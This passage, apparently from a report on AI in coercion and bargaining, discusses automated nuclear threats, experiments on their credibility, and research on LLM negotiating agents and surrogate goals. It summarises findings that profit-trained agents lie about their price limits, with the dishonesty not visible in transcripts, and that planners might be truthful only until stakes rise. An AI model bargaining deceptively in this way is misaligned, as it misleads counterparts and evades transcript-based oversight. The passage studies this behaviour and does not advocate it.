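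More recently, governments have used automatic retaliation as a public threat. In September 2022 North Korea passed a law under which its forces would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered Kim Jong Un's command of them. In *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, Davenport (2022) interpreted this as a warning that killing Kim would not prevent a nuclear response. The word "automatically" may only mean that officers would follow a prewritten plan. Davenport also doubted that a law passed by a largely symbolic legislature would bind the government if it wanted a different policy. The revised constitution described in 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) lets Kim decide whether to delegate authority for a nuclear counterstrike.

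In the summer of 2025, Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to Dead Hand during an online quarrel with Donald Trump. Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in case Medvedev's statements were more than words, according to Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (2025). Washington already knew that Russia could retaliate, so the reminder gave it no new reason to make concessions.

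### How people judge an automated threat

The best evidence on whether automation makes a threat more believable comes from three British experiments. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, asked people to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. Everyone read a vague version of this warning, then an explicit one that Russia would fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO did so. In one variant of the explicit threat, Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other, artificial intelligence would launch the weapon as soon as Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft.

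In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one of the two explicit variants. After the vague warning, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat. People put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when a computer would decide than when Putin would. With the computer deciding, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11 per cent with Putin deciding.

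The wording in the first experiment emphasized that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that phrase for a second experiment with about 1,060 people in February 2024. The automated threat was still more believable, but its advantage in making people back down was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024 they put the milder wording to 117 members of Parliament, who read both explicit variants in random order:

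| Average answer from MPs | Vague threat | Explicit, Putin in control | Explicit, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Chance of nuclear use by mistake if NATO doesn't | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

Automating the threat did not make it more believable to MPs, but it made them about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can reason with a machine, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Backing down from an unprecedented threat might also be easier to explain to voters.

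The first two rows correspond to *p* and *q* in the inequality (*p* − *q*)*H* > *D*, and they show a weakness in automation as a commitment. For MPs, the gap between the two was 12.2 points with Putin in control and 10.9 with the machine. In the first public experiment, automation raised *p* by about 12 points and *q*, the perceived chance of a mistaken launch, by 13. By this measure, automation gave the target no more reason to comply. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of accidents may help the coercer, as in brinkmanship. That would make sense if complying got the machine switched off, but a machine that stays on also threatens targets that comply. Automation nevertheless made respondents more willing to back down, so either they expected compliance to end the danger or they weren't weighing the two risks against each other.

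The experiments also gave the coercer an advantage it would seldom have in practice, because respondents were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. Unlike an aircraft carrier, a computer setting isn't visible, so a government can announce that it has handed control to a machine without doing so, or take control back a minute later. Unless the other side can check, the announcement is no more credible than any other unverified claim.

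Players had already tried this kind of signal in a 2020 wargame, reported in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. To show resolve, they changed how autonomously their systems could act. The speed of those systems then led to unintended escalation. RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, which fits Schelling's account of the garrison in West Berlin. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said killing people over an unmanned aircraft would be disproportionate.

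RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals, particularly signals of de-escalation. The study was exploratory and came before today's language models, so it is now mainly useful as an early list of problems. CSIS's later *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis simulations, run in early 2023 as a randomised trial, that varied what players knew about how far a rival had adopted AI. This information made no observable difference to the players' strategy. The results from the two British public samples are compatible with this finding, because those respondents knew exactly what the machine would do and when. People may care much more about whether anyone can countermand a particular threat than about whether a rival uses AI in general.

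### Should the other side see the objective?

If a neighbour fears what a planner will do after the neighbour complies, the government could show it the planner's objective. That objective might give no credit for a second demand and count any strike after compliance as a failure. A neighbour that believed this would lower its estimate of *q*, and the same threat would be more likely to work. No human leader can offer comparable evidence, since nobody can directly inspect a leader's intentions about when to stop.

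Publishing the objective would also show the neighbour how to exploit it. If the objective treated a nine-tenths withdrawal as compliance, the neighbour would withdraw exactly nine-tenths of its army. It could also fake whatever the planner measures. It would learn which threats the planner would never carry out and the most the government would concede for a settlement. The neighbour would still have to trust that the published objective was the one in use and that nobody would replace it later.

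*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives some evidence on the danger of exploitation. In the study, language models haggled over everyday goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller named a price and sent a message. Each had a private price limit. If the seller would accept as little as $1 and the buyer would pay up to $2, they could share a gain of $1.

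In some games only one side knew the other's limit. With all five off-the-shelf models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the uninformed side took between 58 and 70 per cent of the gain, although game theory predicts that the informed side should take most of it. The uninformed side tended to open with an ambitious price, and the informed side moved towards it.

Training removed this protection against the risks of disclosure. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher score, to train a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to increase its own share of the gain. A trained buyer that knew the seller's limit shifted the price in its own favour by about 45 per cent of the available gain. With one training method, trained sellers pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money by agreeing.

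A government would therefore do best to reveal its demand and its stopping rule, which give the neighbour a reason to comply, but keep its limits and measurements secret, since knowing them would mostly help the neighbour comply as little as possible.

### What training for gain does to promises

Training that rewarded only profit also made the agents less honest. Another language model rated how honest the agents were about their limits, on a scale from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness at their own expense. The off-the-shelf models already scored low, averaging between 1.0 and 1.3 (1 means misleading but technically true) when they knew the other side's limit and the other side didn't know theirs. Training lowered the scores by 0.35 points for buyers and by up to 0.72 for sellers.

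When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one model to play both sides of a negotiation, the agents closed fewer deals, and their combined gain fell by as much as 14 per cent of what was available. In their example of this failure, the messages stayed as bland and friendly as before training while the offers went past the other side's limit, so reading transcripts may not catch it.

A coercer needs the other side to believe its statements, and deception of this kind makes them less believable. Suppose a neighbour thinks it equally likely that a government will be satisfied with the island or will attack anyway, so *q* is 0.5. With *p* at 0.8, *H* at 100 and *D* at 40, the left side of the inequality is 30, which is less than *D*, so the neighbour refuses. If a planner promised restraint only when the promise was true, its promise would bring *q* close to zero and the left side close to 80.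 A planner trained for gain makes the promise whether or not it is true. The neighbour therefore learns nothing from it, *q* stays at 0.5, and the neighbour refuses even when the promise is sincere. Threats lose their value in the same way if the planner issues them whenever they might be useful.

An AI planner's exposed lie could do wider damage than a lie by a diplomat, whom a government can replace. If several ministries or allies use copies of the same planner, a lie by one copy is evidence that the others may also be dishonest.

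The bargaining agents had no memory of earlier deals, so a lie never hurt them later. Training over a long series of crises, with opponents who remember, would penalise lies that those opponents discover. It might also teach a planner to be truthful until the stakes are high enough, which is how Payne interpreted the gap between Claude's signals and its actions. The study trained only one small model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so stronger planners may behave differently.

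### Redirecting threats

Other researchers have looked for ways to limit the harm when a threat fails. In 2017, Tobias Baumann proposed that owners give their AI agents a surrogate goal, an extra goal added so that others will threaten something harmless instead of something the owner values.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, use the example of a company that threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking a rival's business unless the rival leaves the market. The rival gives its agent a surrogate goal, which is to care as much about the company burning $100 as about it spending $100 on the adverts. The company can now threaten to burn the money instead, which costs it the same and is just as likely to work. Suppose the adverts would do $500 of damage and the agent refuses four times in ten. Without the surrogate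 goal, the expected damage is $200 per threat if the company always follows through when the agent refuses. With the surrogate goal, the expected damage is zero, because the company burns only its own money.

An agent that never gave in would also discourage threats, but the company would lose out and might resist or ignore that policy, whereas a surrogate goal leaves the company no worse off. For the surrogate goal to work, the company must believe that the agent cares about burnt money. Even then, the company has no reason to switch threats, since both work equally well. The owner could give it one by making the agent slightly less likely to give in to the advert threat. If the company didn't notice the change, however, the agent would refuse more often and more damage could follow.

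The experiments tested whether language models could react the same way to ordinary threats and to threats to burn money. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. Simply instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked best. A three-step method did almost as well. The model detects a threat to burn money, rewrites it as the ordinary threat, and answers the rewritten version in a fresh conversation. That last step never mentions surrogate goals, which prevents the model from refusing on the grounds that the threat is harmless.

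A model with the new goal might also start protecting banknotes for no reason. In 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody made a threat, the three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points and fine-tuning by about 9, so the three-step method looks better overall. However, the models were old, and GPT-3.5, which was used for the fine-tuning, refused to rewrite threats so often that its three-step results covered only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

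Oesterheld and colleagues tested only the agent under threat. No second agent chose whether to threaten the money or the business, so it is still unknown whether coercers would threaten the money instead. The tested agents also had only two options, to give in or refuse. A real business could answer hostile adverts with adverts of its own, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burnt money would be.

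Governments would find surrogate goals harder to use. To make such a goal credible, a state would have to let its planner give up something valuable, perhaps part of a province, to stop an adversary from burning its own money. A cabinet that could overrule the planner would almost certainly do so, and the adversary would know that. A harmless substitute also cannot replace denial, because burning money does not damage an army's supply lines. Surrogate goals are more promising where software already has authority to settle small disputes, as in commercial bargaining, and where the threatened harm is only a means of pressure.
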